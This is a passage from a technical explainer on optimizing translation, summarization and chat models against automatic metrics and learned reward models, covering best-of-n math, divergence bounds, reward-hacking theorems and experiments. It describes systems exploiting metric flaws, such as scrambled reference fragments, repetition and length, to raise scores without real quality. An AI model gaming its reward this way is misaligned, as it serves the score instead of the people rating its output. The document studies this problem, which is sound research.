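The more important limit is that the systems have to stay the same. The human ratings measure $b_1 - b_2$, the difference between the metric's biases for two particular systems. Suppose the developers train System 1 on the metric and its score rises by 3 points. If they keep using the old correction of 4 points, they will report an improvement of 3 points, but the entire gain could be an increase in $b_1$, with no improvement that people would notice. New human ratings would reveal this and restore the guarantee for the retrained system, but only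 until the next round of training.

### Two tests of a metric

Liu and colleagues propose two requirements for a caption metric, which also apply to translations and summaries: texts that people find good should score high, and texts that score high should be good in people's judgment. BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr did not fully meet even the first requirement. The best programs in the 2015 captioning contest outscored human captions on these metrics, although people were much better at the task. SPICE, which compares objects and relations instead of word sequences, ranked the human captions first. But it failed the second requirement, since a model trained on SPICE wrote long captions full of repeated phrases.

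The first requirement concerns the probability that a good text scores high, and the second the probability that a high-scoring text is good. The second probability depends on which texts the systems produce. Suppose researchers validate a metric on 500 good and 500 bad texts, and 450 of the good ones and 50 of the bad ones score high. Then 90% of good texts score high and 90% of high-scoring texts are good, so the metric appears to meet both requirements.

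Now suppose the 50 bad texts with high scores all use the same trick, such as repeating phrases that are likely to be in the reference, and a system trained on the metric learns it. Of the system's next 1,000 texts, 900 are bad but score high because they use the trick. The other 100 are good, and 90 of them score high. Good texts still have a 90% chance of a high score, but only 90 of the 990 high-scoring texts, or about 9%, are good, even though the metric would give any particular text the same score as before.

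In this example, the validation data at least contained the trick. A trained system can also produce texts unlike any that earlier systems wrote, and the usual validation gives no direct information about those texts. Changing a metric's scores in any way for texts outside the validation sample would leave its measured correlation with human ratings the same. If a type of bad text makes up one in 100,000 outputs of existing systems, a sample of 10,000 rated outputs has a 90% chance of containing none.

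Real metrics aren't arbitrary functions. BLEU's formula is public, so anyone can work out how it would score unusual texts, but the answer is often unfavorable. In "the committee passed the new budget on friday", the word "passed" breaks the match with the reference and divides the sentence into three blocks, "the committee", "passed" and "the new budget on friday". BLEU counts matches inside the blocks, and rearranging the blocks neither adds nor removes matches, so all six orders score 52.5, including "passed the new budget on friday the committee". A long translation with ten such blocks has $10!$, or about 3.6 million, orders with the same score, as long as no new matches arise where blocks meet. Callison-Burch and colleagues used this argument in 2006 to show that BLEU permits an enormous number of bad translations.

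BLEU could still agree with human ratings in validations because translation systems don't shuffle their output. Training on cross-entropy makes scrambled sentences improbable, so the validations don't test whether BLEU can detect them. The agreement between BLEU and human raters may therefore depend partly on the training loss, which makes systems unlikely to produce text that BLEU can't score reliably. This is also a reason to keep some cross-entropy in the loss when training on a metric.

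WMT tries to cover some of the untested texts with challenge sets, for which researchers write examples that they expect metrics to misjudge. The 2025 sets showed that metrics could still give high scores to fluent text with irrelevant content. An unplanned challenge also arose in the ordinary test data when some systems translated English into Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of the required Cyrillic. The automatic filter that chose systems for human evaluation did not exclude them. Lavie and colleagues then checked how well each metric identified catastrophic translations, those that the first annotator had rated below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second annotator achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 86%, while BLEU reached 18% with its most favorable cutoff.

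Challenge sets only contain failures that somebody thought of or noticed. A system that trains on a metric, or searches for outputs with high scores, can find others. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which ranks systems by automatic metrics, warns that its ranking may favor systems that choose among candidate translations with a quality metric or with minimum Bayes risk decoding, and says that the human ranking will replace it. Gehrmann expects that any metric or reward model may track human preferences well on typical texts but diverge from them on rare ones. The most direct way to check the second requirement is to optimize a system for the metric and have people rate its output.

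## Why selecting for a high score widens the gap

The simplest way to optimize for a metric is *best-of-n*, which means sampling $n$ outputs from a model and keeping the one that scores highest. The model doesn't change, so a short calculation can show the effect of the selection.

Suppose an output's score is its quality plus an error, $S = Q + E$. Quality is the average rating that people would give the output. The error is everything else that moves the score, such as a lucky choice of synonym. Both have an average of zero over all the outputs that the model might produce for one input. If $Q$ and $E$ are independent and follow normal distributions with standard deviations $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_E$, the average quality of outputs with score $s$ is

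$$\mathbb E[Q \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}\; s.$$

With equal spreads, the fraction is 1/2, so an output that scores 4 points above average is typically 2 points better than average and 2 points lucky.

Let $m_n$ be the expected highest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.42 for 8 draws, 2.59 for 128 and 3.44 for 2,048. When the spreads are equal, the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma_Q$, so choosing the best of 2,048 raises the score by $3.44\sqrt2$, or about 4.9 standard deviations of quality. Quality rises by half as much, about 2.4 standard deviations.

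The other 2.4 is error. In a validation, where nobody selects outputs by score, the errors average out to zero. Among the winners they don't, because a lucky error helped each of them win. The gap between score and quality grows from 1.0 at $n = 8$ to 1.8 at $n = 128$ and 2.4 at $n = 2048$, although the metric scores every text as before. Quality also rises at every step. A developer who looked only at the scores would be right to prefer $n = 2048$ to $n = 8$, but would overestimate the improvement by a factor of two.

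For other spreads, the gain in quality is $\rho\, m_n \sigma_Q$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality among the model's ordinary outputs. Selecting directly by human judgment would gain $m_n \sigma_Q$, so selecting by the metric achieves a fraction $\rho$ of that gain. With equal spreads, $\rho$ is 0.71.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use the same formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to analyze metrics trained on human preferences. They point out that if the formula's assumptions hold, quality must keep rising with the score. In their experiments quality eventually fell, so they concluded that at least one of the assumptions was wrong.

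### Slower gains, no gains and losses

When the gap between score and quality widens, quality may still be rising, but more slowly than the score, so more selection still helps. Quality may also be flat, so more selection wastes computing time, or falling, so more selection does harm. Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

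Normal, independent errors produce only the slower rise. Rare, large errors can produce a fall. Say a metric scores 999 outputs in 1,000 exactly right, but one in 1,000 contains a glitch that adds 10 standard deviations to its score. The table gives the average quality of the selected output, in standard deviations above the model's average:

| | Normal errors | Glitches in average outputs | Glitches in bad outputs |
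| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation before selection | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Best of 8 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Best of 128 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Best of 2,048 | 2.4 | 0.9 | -1.7 |

In the middle column, glitches are unrelated to quality. A sample of 128 outputs usually contains none, so the metric picks the best output. A sample of 2,048 contains at least one 87% of the time, and the metric then picks an ordinary output with a glitch. In the last column, outputs with glitches are 3 standard deviations worse than average, and best-of-2048 is worse than picking an output at random. Yet both metrics with glitches correlate much more strongly with quality than the metric with normal errors, and both are better at $n = 8$.

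If the errors are independent of quality, selection can't push average quality below its starting level. Improving an output while leaving its error unchanged can only raise its chance of winning, so the winners are on average at least as good as the outputs they were chosen from. Average quality can therefore fall below that level only if error and quality are related, for example if glitches occur mainly in bad text.

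If all glitches are equally large, the fall in the middle column is temporary. A sample of a million outputs contains about 1,000 glitches, and selection picks the best text among those. But quality doesn't recover if there are always larger and rarer errors to find. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed errors, which are roughly those where the probability of an error larger than $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. The paper considers selecting every output whose score exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the selected outputs approaches the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. If the error is independent but its tail is thinner than any exponential, as with normal errors, average quality instead grows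 without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit.

This second result requires the error to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality but occurs only in outputs whose quality is within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then almost always go to mediocre outputs with large errors, so quality stops improving. They give the limit of quality as 0, but it should be 1, because the better mediocre outputs still have an advantage over the others.

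Neither limit applies literally to BLEU, which can't exceed 100. For BLEU, the texts that matter are the highest-scoring ones a system can produce. Score and quality can trade off among these texts even if they rise together among ordinary outputs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a metric can learn to reward length far beyond the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues also think that a connection between error and quality best explains the falls seen in experiments, since the scores of the two trained metrics they examined did not appear heavy-tailed.

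### A search for high-BLEU translations

Smith and colleagues examined translations with the highest BLEU scores they could reach. They trained Moses, a phrase-based translation program, on 1.5 million German–English sentence pairs from the European Parliament and used it to translate 52 news documents with 3,052 sentences. A second program then tried random changes to each translated document, such as a different translation of a phrase or a different phrase order, and kept a change only if the document's BLEU rose. The search ran for $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) steps.

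The program calculated BLEU against the human reference, so the search could use the reference at every step. The program gave zero weight to everything else a translation program normally uses, including the language model, which gives higher scores to fluent English.

Mean BLEU rose from 19.3 to 50.4. Document scores had originally ranged from 7.2 to 33.1, and now ranged from 25.9 to 72.5. The researchers compared the two versions of the first 100 sentences, in random order and without labels. They preferred the original in 59 cases and the optimized version in 23, and rated 18 as equal. Sentences that got worse often got much worse, while most improvements were marginal.

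If the two versions had been equally good, a split as uneven as 59 to 23 would occur less than once in 1,000 trials. The comparison was not fully blind, because the researchers had already noticed that many optimized translations looked bad, and scrambled sentences are easy to recognize even without labels. But some of the damage is obvious, as in a sentence whose reference translation is "in this sense, the measures will partially undermine the american democratic system". Moses produced "in this sense, undermine these measures in the democratic system of the united states", which is clumsy, but a reader might work out the meaning. The search turned it into "the democratic system in this sense, the measures partially undermine the american".

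The table shows the number of matching n-grams, counting each punctuation mark as a word. For comparison, it includes a correct literal translation: "in this sense, these measures partially undermine the democratic system of the usa".

| Translation | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | Sentence BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moses | 11/16 | 4/15 | 2/14 | 1/13 | 21.2 |
| After the search | 13/14 | 9/13 | 6/12 | 4/11 | 58.5 |
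| Correct and literal | 12/15 | 6/14 | 3/13 | 1/12 | 28.5 |

All four matching 4-grams in the optimized version come from two long pieces of the reference, "in this sense, the measures" and "partially undermine the american". The phrase "democratic system" belongs after "american", but the optimized version puts it at the start of the sentence, where it still counts as a matching pair. Moving it loses only the few n-grams that cross the breaks. The correct translation has "these" where the reference has "the", and "of the usa" where the reference has "american". These harmless differences break up the correct translation's matches, so it scores less than half as much as the optimized version.

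The poor quality wasn't due to a weak search, because mean BLEU reached 98.4 when Smith and colleagues replaced the human reference with a random translation built from the program's own phrases. With human references it stopped near 50, probably because the program didn't have the phrases to build them. A text with a BLEU score of 100 is practically identical to the reference, so the gap closes at the top of the scale. When a system can't reach the top, its highest-scoring output can be fragments of the reference in the wrong order.

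The search also reached a mean score of 50.2 when it started from random translations that scored 3.6, and the results resembled those of the first search. This time, Smith and colleagues thought the translations had become slightly better. Texts of similar quality can therefore be judged worse or slightly better than the initial translations, depending on how good those were.

The experiment shows that high-BLEU translations can be bad, but not that training on BLEU would produce them. A deployed system has no reference to copy from, and ordinary systems give weight to fluency. Smith and colleagues suggest combining BLEU with the usual features to keep the search among reasonable translations.

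### ROUGE against learned reward models

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tested a milder way of optimizing ROUGE. They used a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained to imitate human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, so every candidate came from a reasonably fluent model.

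The study compared ROUGE with three *reward models*, which are learned metrics. To provide training data, people read two summaries of the same post and chose the better one. A reward model scores each summary, and training raises the preferred summary's score relative to the other's. The final data set contains about 65,000 comparisons.

Human labelers then judged the selected summaries. Selecting by ROUGE improved them only up to a point, and quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower preference rate than with any of the reward models. After the peak, quality appeared to decline much faster with ROUGE. ROUGE did worse even though it compares each candidate with a human summary of the post, which the reward models didn't have. Reward models also fail under heavier optimization, as a later section describes.

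ROUGE was a weak predictor even before any selection. When labelers compared two summaries from models trained by imitation, ROUGE agreed with them about 57% of the time. In the model with normal errors, a metric picks the better of two outputs with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi},$$

which is 75% with equal spreads. An agreement of 57% corresponds to $\rho = 0.22$, so best-of-2048 should raise quality by about 0.75 standard deviations. This is probably an underestimate, since labelers also disagree with one another. A low $\rho$ can explain why ROUGE's peak was low, but not why there was a peak at all. If quality really did decline, ROUGE's errors can't have been normal and independent of quality.

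Agreement with labelers also depended on which summaries they compared. For summaries from a model trained on human preferences, ROUGE matched the labelers' choices only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models matched them 62% of the time.

### Distance from the starting model

These experiments applied very different amounts of optimization pressure. A common way to compare them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which appeared earlier as the excess cross-entropy. Here $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ compares an optimized model $\pi$ with the model $\pi_0$ it started from, and it grows as $\pi$ gives more probability to outputs that were rare under $\pi_0$.

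For best-of-n there is a formula. Let $u$ be the share of the starting model's outputs that score lower than the selected one. For a randomly chosen output, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ it has the density $n u^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ outputs must all score lower. If no two outputs have the same score, this gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

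The formula gives 1.2 nats for $n = 8$, 3.9 for 128 and 6.6 for 2,048. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) explains that this is only an upper bound, because real models have a limited number of outputs and can sample the same one twice. For example, a model that can produce only two captions, each with probability 1/2, can move at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the program draws.

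The divergence also limits how much quality can change. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that if quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ under the starting model, a divergence of $K$ allows an average gain of at most

$$\min_{t > 0}\left(\frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}\right) = \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

At 6.6 nats, quality can rise by at most 3.6 standard deviations, slightly more than the 3.44 that best-of-2048 would gain with a perfect metric. The same argument applied to $-Q$ shows that quality can't fall by more than 3.6 either. A limit on divergence therefore restricts both benefit and harm, and the metric determines which occurs.

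Developers who train on a metric often subtract a penalty for this divergence. Stiennon and colleagues gave a summary $y$ of post $x$ the reward

$$r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

whose average is the expected score minus $\beta$ times the divergence. They wanted the penalty to keep the model's outputs varied, and to keep them similar to the texts on which they had trained the reward model.

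In the model with normal errors, the best policy under this penalty has a quality gain of $\sigma_Q^2/\beta$ and a divergence of $K = (\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2)/2\beta^2$. The gain is therefore $\rho\,\sigma_Q\sqrt{2K}$, which depends on $\beta$ only through $K$. A stronger penalty makes the model stop earlier on the same curve, but it doesn't improve quality at a given divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early in reinforcement learning, though they warn that this could depend on their settings.

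Human ratings would have been too expensive for their experiments, so a large reward model took the place of people and smaller ones served as the metric. For best-of-n, the large model's score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the metric. They chose this formula using data up to $n = 1000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The term $a\,d$ is the steady gain that normal errors would produce, and they attribute most of the term $b\,d^2$ to texts unlike those in the metric's training data. The curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to the starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence.

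Divergence from the starting model is a poor measure for comparing methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, since a model can change in many ways unrelated to the score. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, labelers gave similar ratings to outputs from the two methods when the average reward was the same, although the models trained with reinforcement learning had diverged further.

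A penalty on divergence can also fail completely if a metric has heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the average score is zero, but one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A model that produces such outputs once in 1,000 times has an average score of about 1 or more, with a divergence of only 0.013 nats. If one output in $10^{18}$ scores above a million, a model that produces those once in 100,000 times raises the average by about 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed error, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected score, an arbitrarily small divergence and practically no gain in quality. They add that a bounded metric prevents this. BLEU and ROUGE are both bounded, so the trade-off among high-scoring texts is the more relevant danger for them.

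For reward models, the amount of human data sets another limit. Aouad and colleagues prove that with $M$ comparisons the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit, and 100 times as many comparisons justify only about 4.6 more nats. They tested this with best-of-n up to $n = 8192$, again with a large reward model in place of people. As they increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest quality reached grew roughly like $\sqrt{\ln M}$. With their smallest reward model, growth like $\ln M$ fitted almost equally well.

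### Theorems about proxy rewards

Researchers have also asked whether any imperfect metric is safe to optimize. In reinforcement learning, the metric is a *proxy reward* that stands in for a *true reward*, here the human rating. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite orders:

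$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected rewards. They prove that if every policy is possible, two rewards that each distinguish between at least some policies are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. For text, this means that a metric must equal the human rating apart from its units and a constant for each input.

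A metric that ranks every individual text correctly can still be hackable. Suppose three translations have metric scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and human ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. A model that always produces the middle one has an average score of 0.50 and an average rating of 0.60. Another model produces the best one 55% of the time and the worst one 45% of the time, so both of its averages are 0.54. Moving from the first model to the second raises the score and lowers the rating. This happens because the averages depend on the distances between scores as well as their order, and the metric scores the middle translation lower than people do.

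Limiting the comparison to policies with nearly the highest possible reward does not avoid the problem. Limiting it to a finite set of policies can, because Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward then has some unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to it, apart from trivial cases. But their definition of unhackable is strict. One pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if the loss in true reward is tiny and no training method would ever move from one policy to the other. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible model, but it doesn't predict what a particular training run will do.

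In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume that the proxy has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward on a starting model's outputs, which validation can measure. They define reward hacking as ending up with a lower true reward than that model. This definition excludes cases where the true reward only rises more slowly, or falls from a peak but ends above its starting level.

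Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the change in quality. Let $\Delta Q$ and $\Delta S$ be the changes in average quality and score, each in units of its standard deviation under the starting model. Then

$$\Delta Q \ge \frac1r\Big(\Delta S - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}\Big), \qquad \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb E_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right].$$

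The theorem does not require the errors to have a particular distribution or to be independent of quality. It only requires that $\pi$ never produce an output that was impossible under $\pi_0$. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ penalizes a large increase in the probability of a rare output much more than the Kullback–Leibler divergence does. If an output has become 1,000 times as probable, it contributes 999 to the average in $\chi^2$, but only $\ln 1000$, or 6.9, to the average in the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

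For best-of-n without ties, $\chi^2$ equals $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, so the theorem's guarantee is easy to compute. With normal scores and $r = 0.71$, the theorem guarantees that best-of-4 raises quality by at least 0.32 standard deviations. The guaranteed gain stays positive up to $n = 12$. At $n = 2048$, $\chi^2$ is about 1,023, and the theorem guarantees only that quality falls by no more than 27 standard deviations. With $r = 0.22$, the estimate for ROUGE, even best-of-2 has practically no guaranteed gain.

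A high correlation alone does not guarantee improvement at $n = 2048$. In the earlier example with glitches in bad outputs, quality fell by 1.7 standard deviations even though $r$ was 0.95. The theorem allows a fall of 3.1 standard deviations in that case.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose subtracting a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the reward during training. They tested this on a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Without a penalty, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best setting of each penalty, it rose to 16.94 using $\chi^2$ and 16.81 using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Repeated runs with the Kullback–Leibler penalty varied by 0.27, so the experiment is good evidence for using a penalty but little evidence for preferring $\chi^2$.

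## Translation and chat models trained on BLEU

Unlike the search that produced scrambled high-BLEU translations, a system trained on BLEU can raise its score on new sentences only by using patterns it learned in training. Several teams have trained such systems and asked people to judge the output. Some found a clear improvement, and others found none.

### Minimum risk training for Chinese

Shen and colleagues found the largest improvement. They trained a recurrent network on 2.56 million Chinese–English sentence pairs with cross-entropy until its BLEU on a validation set peaked, after about 20 hours. Further cross-entropy training made the score drop sharply. They then switched to minimum risk training with sentence-level BLEU. BLEU rose by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five test sets. The largest gain was from 33.7 to 40.9.

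Two people compared the old and new translations of 100 random test sentences without knowing which system had produced which. One judged the new translation better in 54 cases, equal in 24 and worse in 22. The other judged it better in 53, equal in 22 and worse in 25. If the systems were equally good, splits this uneven would occur less than once in 300 trials.

In one example, a US delegation consists of a Chinese expert, two Senate foreign policy assistants and a former State Department official. The old system used "chinese" twice and left out the two Senate assistants, while the new one included everybody. BLEU detects such errors well because omissions and repetitions both reduce the share of matching n-grams.

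For English to French and English to German, BLEU rose by only 1.4 and 1.6 points. Shen and colleagues suggest that the gain was larger for Chinese because Chinese is less closely related to English and because each Chinese test sentence had four references instead of one. The extra references were only in the test data, so they could make a gain look larger without having improved the training.

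The team also tried two other metrics as the loss. TER (translation edit rate) is the number of edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, divided by the reference's length, so lower is better. NIST resembles BLEU but gives more weight to rare n-grams. These are the corpus scores on the Chinese validation set:

| Training loss | BLEU | TER | NIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 30.48 | 60.85 | 8.26 |
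| Sentence BLEU | 36.71 | 53.48 | 8.90 |
| Sentence TER | 30.14 | 53.83 | 6.02 |
| Sentence NIST | 32.32 | 56.85 | 8.90 |

Training on BLEU, rather than on sentence-level TER, produced the best corpus TER, by 0.35 points. Shen and colleagues think this may be because the loss scores single sentences while the evaluation scores the whole corpus. This mismatch is between two formulas and does not involve human judgment.

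Training on TER also lowered NIST by more than a quarter. Shorter output would produce this pattern, since BLEU and NIST have a separate penalty for brevity and TER doesn't.

### Google's system

Google's engineers trained on GLEU, their substitute for BLEU on single sentences, which pools all sequences of one to four words:

$$\text{GLEU} = \min\left(\frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in the output}},\ \frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}\right).$$

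The reference about the committee in the first section's example has 30 such n-grams. The candidate with "passed" has 26, of which 17 match, giving a precision of 0.65, a recall of 0.57, and a GLEU of 0.57. The newspaper-style sentence, whose BLEU was zero, has 10 matches and a GLEU of 0.33. GLEU therefore avoids the problem of zero scores. But the candidate with the wrong day gets 0.73, so a factual error still lowers the score less than a synonym does.

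After ordinary training, the engineers maximized a mixture of log-probability and expected GLEU, written $r$:

$$\alpha \sum_i \log P(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}) + \sum_i \mathbb E_{y \sim P}\big[r(y, y^{(i)})\big], \qquad \alpha = 0.017.$$

The baseline was the average GLEU of 15 sampled translations. In an update based on a single sample, one that scored 0.1 above this average would count about six times as much as the reference. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* reports these BLEU scores:

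| | Cross-entropy only | With GLEU training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French, one model | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| French, eight models together | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| German, one model | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| German, eight models together | 26.20 | 26.30 |

On the German development set, the single model had gained about 0.4 points, but this gain disappeared on the test set.

Better search settings could produce part of the French gain without GLEU training. When the program searched only for the most probable translation, GLEU training raised BLEU on the French development set from 30.3 to 32.0. When the engineers also tuned the search settings for translation length and for covering the whole source sentence, GLEU training raised BLEU from 31.4 to 32.2. The gain fell from 1.7 points to 0.8, probably because GLEU training and the search settings both reduced omissions.

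The average human rating for French barely changed, from 4.46 to 4.44. The engineers offer three possible explanations: 500 sentences may be too few, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for raters to notice, or BLEU may not match what people consider a good translation.

A rough calculation helps to weigh these explanations. The neural system had beaten the older phrase-based one by 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points. At that rate, a gain of 0.81 BLEU points would correspond to 0.14 rating points. If the difference between a sentence's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1 to 1.5, the average over 500 sentences has a 95% margin of ±0.09 to ±0.13. A true gain of 0.14 is therefore unlikely, but a gain of 0.05 could have gone undetected. The rate also comes from comparing two very different systems and may not apply to two versions of one model.

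The result made the engineers question whether the extra training improved the translations or only their BLEU scores. They left this training out of their experiments on Google's much larger production data.

### BLEU against a similarity score

*Beyond BLEU* (Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2019) compared two rewards under the same training method. The models translated Czech, German, Russian and Turkish into English, with 208,000 to 284,000 training pairs per language. After cross-entropy training, they continued with minimum risk training on either BLEU or SIMILE, the paper's own score.

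SIMILE represents each sentence as the average of 300-number vectors for its word pieces, learned from 16.8 million pairs of paraphrases. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their average vectors. In early experiments, training on similarity alone led to long sentences with repeated words, so the researchers multiplied the similarity score by a penalty for any difference in length from the reference.

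An average doesn't depend on word order, so a scrambled sentence would get the same SIMILE score as a fluent one. Wieting and colleagues kept cross-entropy in the loss to preserve fluency. The candidates were also the model's eight most probable translations, which are unlikely to be scrambled.

For each language, translators rated how well the three systems conveyed the meaning of 200 references, on a scale from 0 to 5:

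| Source language | BLEU: cross-entropy | BLEU: trained on BLEU | BLEU: trained on SIMILE | Rating: cross-entropy | Rating: trained on BLEU | Rating: trained on SIMILE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Czech | 17.02 | 17.38 | 17.60 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| German | 27.52 | 27.92 | 28.56 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Russian | 17.92 | 17.97 | 18.44 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Turkish | 14.47 | 15.10 | 15.47 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

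Training on BLEU raised BLEU in all four languages but lowered the human rating in three. None of the three drops was statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence of no improvement than of harm. The systems were also poor to begin with. A rating of 1 means the topic is right but the meaning is different.

Raters scored SIMILE significantly higher than BLEU for German and Russian, and the difference for Czech was almost significant. For Turkish, SIMILE had the highest BLEU score but by far the lowest rating. Repetition was a serious problem in the Turkish output, and Wieting and colleagues suspect that SIMILE works only if the starting model is good enough.

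Training on SIMILE even raised BLEU more than training on BLEU did, in every language. The researchers think this is because BLEU gives no credit for a near miss, so it often gives two candidates the same score when one is closer to being right. A tie gives the optimizer no basis for raising the probability of the better candidate over the other. On the German validation set, BLEU gave two candidates for the same sentence different scores in 85% of cases, compared with 99% for SIMILE.

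BLEU can also rank a worse translation above a better one. For the reference "All that stuff sure does take a toll", the system trained on BLEU produced "None of this takes a toll", which means the opposite but has a sentence BLEU of 26.0. The SIMILE system's "All of this is certain to take its toll" scored 18.9.

### Hallucinated translations

An average rating can hide a change in one type of error. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) studied hallucinations, which they define as translations that are at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. They trained German–English models on medical texts and tested them on software texts, laws, the Koran and film subtitles. Two native German speakers assessed the fluency and adequacy of 500 out-of-domain translations per system.

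| Training | BLEU, medical | BLEU, other areas | Hallucinations, other areas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 58.3 | 9.7 | 35% |
| Then minimum risk | 58.4 | 10.2 | 29% |
| Cross-entropy with label smoothing | 58.9 | 11.2 | 33% |
| Then minimum risk | 58.8 | 12.0 | 26% |

Minimum risk training scored four sampled translations per sentence with BLEU. It significantly reduced hallucinations in both comparisons, although BLEU on medical texts barely changed. One cross-entropy model translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it", a phrase that would suit a medicine leaflet. After minimum risk training, the translation was "We have found it".

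BLEU can detect this kind of error because the leaflet phrase shares no words with the reference. But the training used only medical sentences, where the cross-entropy models hallucinated just 1% to 2% of the time. The improvement on other texts therefore probably came from a more general change in the model.

Wang and Sennrich attribute hallucination to *exposure bias*, the mismatch between training and use described in the first section. A model trained only on correct beginnings may rely too much on the words it has already written and too little on the source. If its first words are wrong, it then continues with a fluent sentence unrelated to the source.

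To test this, they measured the probability a model gave each word of a correct translation and of a random medical sentence of the same length. After the first few words, the cross-entropy model gave the two about the same probability, even though the random sentence was unrelated to the source. Minimum risk training raised the probability of the correct translation more than that of the random sentence.

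The experiment doesn't separate the effect of BLEU from the effect of training on the model's own output, but a comparison with another method could. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes replacing 10% of the words with random ones during training, which exposes a model to faulty beginnings without any reward. If this reduced hallucinations as much as training on BLEU did, BLEU would explain little of the reduction.

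### BLEU as a reward for chat models

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that BLEU works better than expected for chat models, though it seems unsuited to requests as different as writing a letter and explaining a program, which usually have many good answers. The researchers took 889 requests from a website where users vote for the better of two answers, and had other language models write reference answers.

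With five references, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time, compared with 76% to 78% for two strong reward models. Always choosing the longer answer matched the users' choice 65.1% of the time, so length alone could account for more than half of BLEU's advantage over chance. BLEU's agreement also depended on the quality of the references, and was over 72% with a single reference from a strong model but 60.9% with references from a very small one.

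Chang and colleagues then trained three models with GRPO, sampling eight answers per request. They started with 50,000 requests, mostly for writing, because BLEU had agreed well with users on writing and poorly on mathematics. From these they kept the 5,000 on which the starting model's BLEU was lowest. The references were partly human-written and partly from language models. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge:

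| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Cross-entropy on the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

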